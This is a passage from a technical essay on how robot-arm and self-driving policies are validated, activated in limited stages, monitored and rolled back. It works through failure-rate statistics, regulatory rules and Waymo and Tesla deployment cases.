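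Cowling's study includes the clearest case of an open-loop score failing to predict performance on a real arm. It compared scores on 25 recorded demonstrations with 930 runs on the arm, and the group of policies with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring, because the error for these policies covered only 24 steps ahead, while another kind of policy was scored over 100 steps. Most of the failures occurred because the arm never left its resting position, which happened in 96% of runs.

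A recording of a successful demonstration cannot show an arm failing to start, because the demonstrator always moves. After training on 200 demonstrations, two kinds of policy had almost equal errors over the same 50 steps, at 4.98 and 5.11, but one succeeded in 38% of runs and the other in 73%. Nearly all of that gap came from runs in which the arm never started moving. Among runs in which it did, the success rates were 71% and 73%. These results come from one task on one arm, and other machines may fail to start much less often.

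A shadow run could easily miss the same fault in the warehouse. At the start of a pick, the candidate would propose staying still. If it were in control, this would leave the arm standing in front of the shelf. In the shadow run, however, the active version would move the arm, and from then on the candidate would receive images of a pick already under way and might propose sensible movements. The log would contain a brief disagreement at the start of each pick, which might fall within a loose threshold.

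Cowling suggests testing for this fault offline by showing a policy the opening images of a demonstration and checking whether its proposed actions would move the arm within a second. Engineers could run the same check at the start of every live pick.

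## How much evidence is enough to activate

The warehouse candidate now has results from simulation, a hardware bench and a shadow run. It has never had full control at the real shelf, so its developers have to infer how it will behave there from tests that each left something out. Singh and colleagues treat a decision to deploy as this kind of inference and recommend writing it out so that a reviewer can check each step.

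### The claim and its six assumptions

The tester first records which system ran, in what set-up, with which safeguards and over which scenarios, along with how the result was measured and how uncertain it is. For the arm, the record might read, "In the simulator, with the force limiter on, the candidate lifted 4,800 of 5,000 cartons undamaged, or 96%, give or take half a percentage point." The deployment claim is a separate statement, such as "The candidate can replace the active version at the shelf." The record supports that claim only to the extent that six kinds of assumption hold.

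- *Fidelity.* The test reproduced whatever the claim depends on, such as friction and the delay between a command and the movement.
- *Coverage.* The scenarios that ran include the ones that matter at the shelf, such as wet cartons in low sun.
- *Observability.* The instruments recorded what would reveal a failure. A force sensor that takes readings too slowly can miss the spike that crushes a carton.
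- *Containment.* Safeguards limited the harm that the test itself could do.
- *Transfer.* There is a reason to expect the result to carry over to the shelf, such as agreement between paired trials.
- *Governance.* Somebody has the authority to review the records, and the developers have settled how those records enter the decision. A final report that leaves out failed scenarios makes a result look broader than it was, even if every remaining record is genuine.

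When developers write down their assumptions, critics can challenge a specific one. For example, if the arm collides with the shelf only when the policy's commands arrive late, the assumption about delay is wrong, and the developers know which test to repeat.

### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, including timing, network realism and the behaviour of motors and objects in contact. A *strong* grade requires documented measurements that others can review. *Moderate* evidence is plausible but incompletely validated, *weak* evidence is partial or indirect, and *absent* means there is none. Write e(d) for the grade on dimension d, and Rel(D) for the dimensions that the deployment claim D cannot do without. The strongest grade the claim can receive is

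L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D).

In Singh and colleagues' robot-manipulation case, a hypothetical robot arm has a high success rate in a large simulation campaign, and paired trials have compared its simulated and real results on ordinary tasks. Its developers want to claim that it can work safely beside people. Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for that claim as follows.

| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
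|---|---|---|
| Observability | Strong | The simulator's full state is on record |
| Control over conditions | Strong | Scripts vary the conditions on purpose |
| Scale | Strong | Many runs take place in parallel |
| Transfer to the real robot | Moderate | Paired trials cover ordinary tasks only |
| Motors and contact | Weak | Nobody has validated the contact forces |
| Timing | Weak | Nobody has measured the full delay under load |
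| Attacks and faults | Weak | Nobody has tried trigger objects or false depth readings |

The claim is therefore weak. Another million simulated runs would not strengthen it, because the evidence is already strong on scale. Fixing the timing evidence alone would not strengthen it either, because two other necessary dimensions would still be weak. The evidence does support a narrower claim about how policies compare on ordinary tasks under the tested conditions.

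The case is a worked example with no new experiment, and Singh and colleagues say that the grades are their own judgement. Its most useful part is the list of what to measure next.

### Whether the rule is too strict

The rule can seem harsh when several stages test for the same fault. Two mediocre tests can together provide good evidence if they miss faults for different reasons. Suppose simulation misses 40% of the candidate's timing faults and the hardware bench misses 30%. If the two miss faults independently, only 12% go undetected. But if neither test loads the arm's computer the way a working day does, both may miss the same faults, and up to 30% could still go undetected.

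The minimum applies across different dimensions, so the formula allows a reviewer to combine two timing tests into one better grade for timing, though Singh and colleagues give no method for doing so. They also count each necessary step between stages, so a poorly supported step from software tests to hardware tests limits a claim about the field. That would be too strict for anything the testers later measured directly. Once they have timed the safety relay on the real arm, the relay's response in software no longer matters. The definition of Rel(D) would then let the testers drop that step, but they would have to say why. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient.

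A hardware guard can also change what evidence is necessary. If a relay cuts the power whenever grip force passes a limit, the claim that the arm never exceeds that force depends mainly on the relay's sensor, its speed and its ability to stop the arm. Testers then don't need evidence about the policy's vision to support this claim, unless the guard relies on the same camera.

In another respect the rule is too lenient. Suppose a claim needs five assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, all five hold with a probability of only 77%, yet a minimum over five equally good grades is no lower than any one of them. Singh and colleagues accept this: their rule sets a ceiling, and strong grades throughout do not prove that a claim is true. I would therefore

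 use the rule to turn claims down, and look elsewhere for reasons to accept one.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes a less sweeping version. Low scores on safety, security, governance, software updates or the limits of the site would block a deployment or cap its rating, however well the robot does its task. Other weaknesses, such as high maintenance costs, would only lower the rating. The proposal comes with no field data. Ando suggests testing it by checking whether robots with high early scores need fewer human interventions later, which would be a good test of any such framework.

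### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some assumptions need a number. If the candidate fails with probability p on each pick, and picks are independent, it gets through n picks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 picks without a failure. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass that test about one time in twenty.

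At 10,000 picks a day, one arm would finish a 30,000-pick test in three days. Showing that the arm injures someone on fewer than 1 in 10 million picks would take 30 million picks, or more than eight years. Fifty arms could do it in two months, but an unproven candidate would have to control all fifty.

Requiring zero failures also makes good candidates more likely to be rejected. The table shows plans that allow a few failures while keeping the same 5% risk of passing a candidate that fails once in 10,000 picks.

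| Failures allowed | Picks needed | Passes if it fails 1 in 20,000 | Passes if it fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 46% | 99% |

Under the strictest plan, a candidate twice as good as required fails the test more than three times in four. Developers have to choose the plan in advance, because if they start with the first row and move down one row after each failure, stopping at the third, the chance of passing the bad candidate rises from 5% to about 9%.

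### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets testers check the results after every trial without increasing the risk in this way. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers choose an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. They then track how many times more probable the results are under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one.

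The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by about 10, and every 10,000 picks without a failure multiply it by about 0.41. To keep the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a candidate at about 5% each, testers accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19 and reject it when the ratio reaches 19. A candidate with no failures passes after about 33,000 picks, and each failure adds about 26,000 picks to that total. Two failures within the first 18,000 picks lead to rejection.

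On average, this takes about 42,000 picks for a candidate at the acceptable rate and 25,000 for one at the unacceptable rate. A fixed plan with similar risks needs 63,000, although testers could stop it at the third failure. A flawless candidate saves no picks, since it needs 33,000 rather than 30,000. The saving comes from settling the other cases in fewer picks, especially by removing bad candidates sooner.

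### What breaks the count

The formula assumes independent trials, and picks on the same day are rarely independent. Suppose the candidate drops 1% of cartons on days when low sun falls on damp cardboard, and none on other days. If one day in a hundred is like that, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Three days of testing supply 30,000 picks, but there is a 97% chance that none of those days is a bad one and the candidate passes with a perfect record. Under the formula, that chance would be only 5%. Each day is effectively one trial for this fault, so the developers have three trials and would need about 300 days of testing.

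The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a new supplier's thin cartons later make up 1 in 200 picks, the failure rate could rise to 1 in 200, however good the earlier record was.

A software update restarts the count of picks, because the earlier ones tested a different policy. With a new version every 30 days, one arm makes at most 300,000 picks with each, so even a month without failures cannot show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Some old evidence may still apply. If an update changes only the grip on torn cartons, and tests confirm that everything else behaves as before, the record for sound cartons keeps much of its value. But this has to be argued for each update, and Ando warns that updating a whole fleet can invalidate an old safety argument.

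Developers also cannot reach the required number of trials by counting shadow runs or simulations. In a shadow run the system proposes lifts without performing them, so 30,000 sensible proposals do not count as 30,000 successful lifts. Simulated picks can show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but if the simulator may be wrong by one percentage point, the real rate could still be 1 in 100. Combining simulated and real trials corrects the simulator's average bias but does little to account for failures too rare to appear in the real trials.

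### The RAND argument and the replies to it

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death, or twelve and a half years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate precisely, or proving a modest improvement, would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

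One option is to count events that are more frequent than deaths, such as injury crashes. Bocchino and colleagues report that Waymo had driven 20 million autonomous miles by 2021. We can infer almost nothing about deaths from that distance, because even at the human rate there would be an 80% chance of none. But suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on the same roads. They would have about 20 in that distance. If the driverless cars had 10, the chance of 10 or fewer at the human rate would be about 1%. This works only if injury crashes are a good guide to deaths, and a system could plausibly have fewer small collisions but still make a few disastrous mistakes.

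Testers can also make dangerous situations more common. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues described training simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighting the results to allow for how rare such behaviour is. They estimated that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The weighting is accurate only if the model of how often real drivers behave this way is accurate.

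In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves turned to how safe self-driving cars should be before they are allowed on the road. They argued that allowing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. A lower threshold makes the measurement problem worse, because a 10% improvement is much harder to demonstrate than a 90% one.

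### What should carry the decision

Few developers rely on one kind of evidence, but they disagree about which should count most.

The argument for validated simulation is that the most important tests are too dangerous or too rare to run any other way. Waymo's account in Bocchino and colleagues describes scenarios taken from driving logs, research data and reconstructed crashes. The simulator reproduces the sensors' range, field of view and delay, and engineers check its performance against tests on the vehicle. It can run the same crash with every new version, so testing an update takes computing time instead of years of driving. Simulations of rare crashes are hard to validate, though, because there is little real data to check them against.

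Supporters of fleet data point out that real roads, unlike a simulator, need no validation because they contain every situation at its true frequency, including those nobody thought to simulate. Waymo uses its road miles as a direct measure of performance. But data on how a candidate system behaves in control are available only after someone has given it control, so fleet data are much more useful for justifying an expansion than a first activation.

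A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its supporters hold that neither simulation nor mileage can show this alone, and that a developer should have to explain how the different kinds of evidence fit together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN drafters chose this approach over a single pass mark. A familiar weakness is that records of a process can stand in for technical validation, as Singh and colleagues warn. The same people also usually build the system and write the argument for it.

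Of the three, the safety case is the best basis for the decision, because only it can include what the other two leave out. But it adds no evidence of its own, so a safety case for the warehouse arm that does not state the simulator's measured error or the number of real picks should not persuade anyone.

### What the rules for vehicles require

The United Nations rules of June 2026 come in two instruments. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that one is a global technical regulation, number 26. It does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that each participating country is expected to start adopting the rules into its own law, and must give written notice if it decides that it cannot.

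The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members on 30 July 2026 that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). On the same page, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

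Manufacturers must still run virtual, track and real-world tests under the global regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The summary mentions no separate shadow run. Authorities then run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission note of April 2026, summarised in the same source, says that these tests may also be virtual if they stay within what the simulation tools can do.

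How credible a simulator must be is less settled. Detailed guidance was still a draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for a revised version. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues in separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. A reviewer would need these to estimate a real failure rate from a simulated one.

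EU Regulation 2022/1426, already in force, applies only to fully automated vehicles in three uses: within a set area, on a set route between hubs, and for automated parking. Manufacturers must show that the system is free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Kalra and Paddock found this comparison very hard to make by driving. The regulation also sets criteria for judging results from virtual tools, covering what a tool can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how competently people use it, and whether it suits the purpose.

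The March 2026 amendment adds specific tests for automated parking. Until then, the European Commission had allowed type approval of driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year. Parking was the first use it exempted from that limit. The car may travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object that the system must detect. Testers place that object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car has to stop.

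One success in each of the eight locations would be valuable evidence that the system can do the task. It would be almost worthless as evidence of how often the system fails, because with no failures in eight trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 31%. The rest of the case for activation has to come from the manufacturer's own tests and monitoring.

### What the EU AI Act adds

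The AI Act covers fewer physical products than its name suggests. Legislators amended it in 2026, so a developer has to check the current text before relying on the 2024 provisions, which made the following distinctions.

Annex I of the 2024 Act divides products into two groups. The first includes machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system that serves as a safety component in one of these is high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment. The warehouse arm is machinery, but its grasping skill would fall under the high-risk rules only if it performed a safety function. The second group includes cars, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft, including drones. For this group, the Act leaves the technical requirements to each sector's own law, so a driverless taxi falls mainly under rules such as Regulation 2022/1426. The Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes apply to this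 group only where sector law has adopted the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

High-risk systems under the Act have to pass a conformity assessment. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, but Singh and colleagues point out that this presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

The 2024 text also allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, for a separate list of high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control. The developer needs an approved plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This condition is easier to meet with software that ranks job applicants, or in a shadow run, than with a robot in control.

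## Limited activation, monitoring and rollback

When the candidate starts moving real cartons, the warehouse's engineers begin to see the actual consequences of its actions, such as crushed cardboard, startled workers or an untidier shelf. Earlier tests either left these consequences out or predicted them with a model.

Limited activation keeps the harm small while the engineers find out. The expected harm of a trial is roughly

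E = N · h · λ · u · c,

where N is the number of machines, h the hours each one works, λ the number of dangerous errors per hour, u the share of those errors that nothing stops in time, and c the average harm that an unstopped error does. Each restriction lowers one or more of these factors, but it may also hide a fault.

### What each restriction limits

Running the candidate on one arm instead of fifty lowers N. It also limits how often a fleet repeats a single mistake, since machines with the same software tend to fail in the same way. On 18 May 2026, seven of Waymo's driverless taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car could have revealed that fault, but rare faults take longer to appear when fewer machines are running. At 10,000 picks a day each, one arm takes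 ten days on average to meet a fault that occurs once in 100,000 picks, while fifty arms take about five hours.

Restricting the trial to a small area lowers λ by keeping difficult situations out. The warehouse might start the candidate in an aisle far from the loading door, where low sun never reaches the cartons. The trial would be safer but would provide no evidence about how the candidate handles damp cartons in glare.

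Low speed lowers both u and c. A machine moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, stops within a distance of vt + v²/2a. With a reaction time of 20 milliseconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 12 centimetres to stop. At half the speed it needs 3.5 centimetres and carries a quarter of the kinetic energy. But halving the speed also halves the position error caused by a late command, so a slow trial can make a timing fault look harmless. A cap on grip force has a similar drawback, because the engineers also need to test the harder grip. They have to raise such limits in steps and treat each step as a new test.

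A human supervisor lowers u. Someone beside the arm can press a stop button, and a safety driver can take the wheel. A remote supervisor can watch several machines but sees only what their cameras send, after a delay. If the video link and returning command take 0.3 seconds in total and the person takes a second to react, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 17 metres before the command arrives. Remote staff may therefore respond to a machine's requests for guidance instead of steering it.

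An independent controller can react much faster than a person. Qin and colleagues group their work with several designs of this kind, including Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001, and "shielding". In a Simplex design, the new policy runs the machine only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it to safety. For the arm, the trusted controller might only brake. It takes over if a scanner detects a person within the stopping distance plus a margin. A shield replaces individual forbidden actions with permitted ones, for example by reducing a grip of 45 newtons to the limit of 40.

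A controller that overrides the candidate system protects only against dangers that somebody has defined and a sensor can measure. Each override also changes what happens next. If the controller reduces the grip on a carton from 45 newtons to 40, for example, the carton may slip when it otherwise would not have. Engineers should log every override as an error by the candidate, even if nothing broke.

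### Supervised trials and unsupervised use

Suppose the candidate makes 10,000 picks with a supervisor beside it. She stops the arm 40 times, and no carton breaks. Without her, the candidate might have crushed anywhere from none to all of those 40 cartons, so the log is consistent with any unsupervised breakage rate from 0 to 0.4%. Engineers can simulate each pick from the moment she stopped it, but the result depends on how the simulator models contact.

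A good supervisor can also make a dangerous candidate look safe. If she catches 95% of dangerous errors, each accident in the trial represents about 20 such errors, and removing her would raise the accident rate twentyfold.

A supervisor also misses more of the system's errors as a session goes on, an effect psychologists have documented since the 1940s in people who watch for rare events. The problem gets worse as the candidate system improves. A supervisor who steps in forty times a day stays alert and practised, while one who steps in once a month may no longer be watching closely when she is needed.

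California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles on public roads in the year to November 2025, and covers the occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Counts of such interventions need careful reading, because a company's count can fall when its software improves, but also when it chooses easier routes or its drivers trust the system more.

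California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. Each phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must also prepare a safety case. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure supports a failure rate no worse than about one in 17,000 miles, so that distance is useful for finding common faults but far too short for finding rare ones.

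### Which signals to watch

After activation, operators watch for events that tend to precede accidents and happen more often, rather than waiting for accidents themselves, which they hope will be too rare to count.

- *Interventions and overrides* show where a person or a safety controller judged the candidate's action unacceptable.
- *Retries* show that an action did not have the expected effect.
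- *Near misses*, such as a hand 5 centimetres from the moving gripper, show how little margin remained. For cars, hard braking is a common substitute.
- *Delays* show that the computer is struggling under the real load.
- *Inputs unlike those tested* show that the candidate has left the conditions its evidence covers. Software can flag an image whose features lie far from those of every test image.

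California's new rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicle immobilizations.

The candidate may handle an unusual input correctly, and it may act wrongly even when it recognises a danger. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo taxi met a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but its software did not make it stop, and it drove on.

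### Setting a trigger

Operators have to decide in advance what reading they will act on. Suppose 2% of the candidate's picks normally need a retry, and software counts the retries in each block of 1,000 picks. The count averages 20, but chance alone moves it by 4 or 5 either way. The table shows how well each trigger detects a real rise in the retry rate to 3%, assuming independent picks and ten blocks a day.

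| Retries that set off the alarm | False alarms, one arm | False alarms, fifty arms | Chance of detecting the rise within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One every 5 days | 10 a day | Over 99% |
| 34 | One every 6 weeks | About 1 a day | 95% |
| 40 | One every 6 years | One every 6 or 7 weeks | 36% |

A trigger that suits one arm can therefore be unusable across a fleet. If every alarm stops an arm for an hour, a fleet with ten false alarms a day loses ten hours of work, and staff will soon learn to restart arms without checking them. Operators can reduce the problem by responding differently to different signals. Contact with a person should stop the arm at once, while a rise in retries might only slow it down until an engineer has looked at the recordings.

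A vehicle that stops needlessly can create a hazard. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions that Waymo taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Stopping under uncertainty may be sensible for one car, but many cars stopping at once for the same reason can block streets.

Operators need a comparison to judge their software's performance, even after a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas its model of an attentive human driver predicted an impact at about 14 mph. This comparison reverses the roles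 in a shadow run, since the software acted and the human driver was hypothetical, but it has the same weakness because nobody can observe the alternative. The model also takes the approach speed as given, although a careful driver might have slowed down earlier outside a school. NHTSA is examining how the taxi behaved in the school zone, including whether it kept to posted speed limits.

### Three ways to step back

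When a trigger fires for good reason, operators have three main options. In a *full rollback*, the previous version takes back control and the candidate stops running. In a *return to shadow status*, the previous version also takes back control, but the candidate keeps running in shadow so engineers can collect more examples of the fault. In a *restriction to safer settings*, the candidate stays in control but no longer works in the conditions where it failed.

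Rollback works only if the previous version lacks the fault. The flood recall covers software from March 2022 to 20 April 2026, so Waymo had no recent release without the fault to go back to. On the day of the incident, it instead used weather controls and map changes to bar all 3,791 affected taxis from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. A permanent remedy was still in development on 6 May.

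A restriction works only if operators can predict where the danger will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that May because its taxis were entering flooded streets. The first restriction was evidently too narrow, or the forecasts behind it were not good enough.

### Reaching a safe state first

Unlike a web server, the warehouse arm may be holding a 2-kilogram carton above a conveyor when the alarm sounds. The old version has never started work from that position or with that grip. Cutting the power may also open the gripper, if the motor or air pressure was keeping it closed. An orderly rollback would look more like this:

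1. The planner stops assigning new picks.
2. The arm slows down, moves to a clear spot and sets the carton down.
3. The gripper opens and the arm withdraws to a known position.
4. The control software deletes any commands still in the queue.
5. The previous version loads, takes a fresh image of the shelf and checks the arm's position.
6. An operator allows it to start the next pick.

A separate routine has to set the carton down because the candidate itself may have failed. Engineers need to test that routine at the candidate's speeds and grip forces before activation. Even in simulation, about a fifth of Qin and colleagues' rollback attempts failed.

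A car in the middle lane of a freeway has even fewer options. At 65 mph it needs about 210 metres to stop at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, and it should not stop in the lane. Something has to keep driving it until it reaches a shoulder or an exit. If the fault is in how the software recognises closed lanes, it may also affect the manoeuvre meant to get the car to safety.

Updating a fleet also takes time. Waymo took from 5 to 17 November 2025 to install one urgent correction on about 3,000 cars. It did this in steps, which is prudent because a correction is itself a candidate and may introduce new faults.

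### The Cybercab rollout

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is a recent example of staged activation. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of vehicles, and that Tesla planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the service began in limited areas with an event for invited guests, soon opened to the public, extended its hours, and reached Dallas on 19 November.

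The expansion took eleven weeks. On 17 November, the number of Cybercabs registered in Texas rose from 573 to 773, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla had other evidence for Dallas, where its taxis drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between January and mid-October. The Cybercab had not yet arrived there, so those miles are better evidence about the city and the shared software than about the new vehicle.

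Neither NHTSA's notice nor the two press accounts give a threshold that Tesla had to meet before adding cars, hours or a city. They describe no driving fault in the Cybercab, and NHTSA's inquiry concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal standards, so there is no failure to trace back to an earlier stage. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can take over in the usual way. Any supervised driving had to happen in other vehicles, in modified Cybercabs or with some other means of control.

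### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained the fault in a filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The taxis already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting at a school bus as obstructing it, and the taxi moved off. The fault lay in the combination of the feature and the new predictions, though each may have seemed reasonable on its own.

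Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. Its field monitoring detected the first known event, which occurred on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph and continued before the stop arm had folded back. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on an urgent correction on 30 October and had installed it in every affected taxi by 17 November. The company linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

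People outside Waymo also noticed its taxis passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed a taxi driving round a bus in September, and that the Austin school district documented 19 cases. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation on 17 October, cites media reports as the reason for it. Outside observers and cameras can thus detect violations even if the developer's own software does not recognise them.

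The August release introduced the fault, so returning to the previous release should have removed it. The recall filing doesn't mention doing this. Waymo may have preferred a correction because the older release lacked other improvements, but that is a guess. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driverless operation at the times when pupils travel. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. The district repeated its request in late January.

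Of the earlier stages, log replay was well suited to showing the fault, although this is an inference because the filing does not list the tests that the August release passed. In recordings of earlier encounters, the active version waits at the bus, where the new release would have proposed driving on. The fault would have appeared in that first proposal, before replay becomes misleading. The test would still have needed enough recordings of school buses and a rule that flagged any movement past an extended stop arm.

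A shadow run could have shown the same disagreement, but a run in June or July would have encountered few school buses with their signals on, because most American schools close for much of the summer.

A small driverless trial would probably have missed the fault. NPR reports that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, so the 12 citations in about seven weeks work out to one per roughly 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile trial would have a 4% chance of producing a citation. If the taxis passed ten buses for every citation, the trial would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one such pass.

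### After the correction

The violations continued after the update. Blad reports that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the correction had worked, because most of the known incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

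NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a later case involving remote supervision. On 12 January 2026, a taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi moved, which may have made the wrong answer seem more plausible.

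Here the software began with the right action, and a person's mistake led it to the wrong one. The November correction would not have helped, since it addressed the taxi's reasoning about obstructing the bus. A shadow run that compared only the software's proposals would also have missed the problem. To find it, testers would have had to include the remote staff, perhaps by parking a bus on a closed site or by sending assistants recorded scenes and counting their wrong answers. This is again an inference, and the investigation was still open when the account appeared. But engineers have reason to monitor the outcome, a taxi passing a stopped bus, as well as the cause they have just repaired.

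### Opening and closing the freeways

Waymo also added freeways in stages. According to CBS News, it started with the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, followed by Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September.

Waymo taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the taxis learned about closures and responded to them. Seven more incursions followed in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

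In November three Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets and said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company filed a further freeway recall on 19 November and had not yet finished the remedy.

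According to the July recall filing, the taxis entered the construction zones because they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. An earlier test stage could plausibly have revealed both causes. Testers can easily place cones and closure signs on a closed site, and a simulator can combine a construction zone with a second hazard in many ways. A shadow run would also have recorded a clear disagreement between the software and the human driver at each closed lane, provided the route passed enough roadworks. It is harder to tell which stage could have revealed the problems behind the November incidents, because Waymo has not published the tests that its June software passed.
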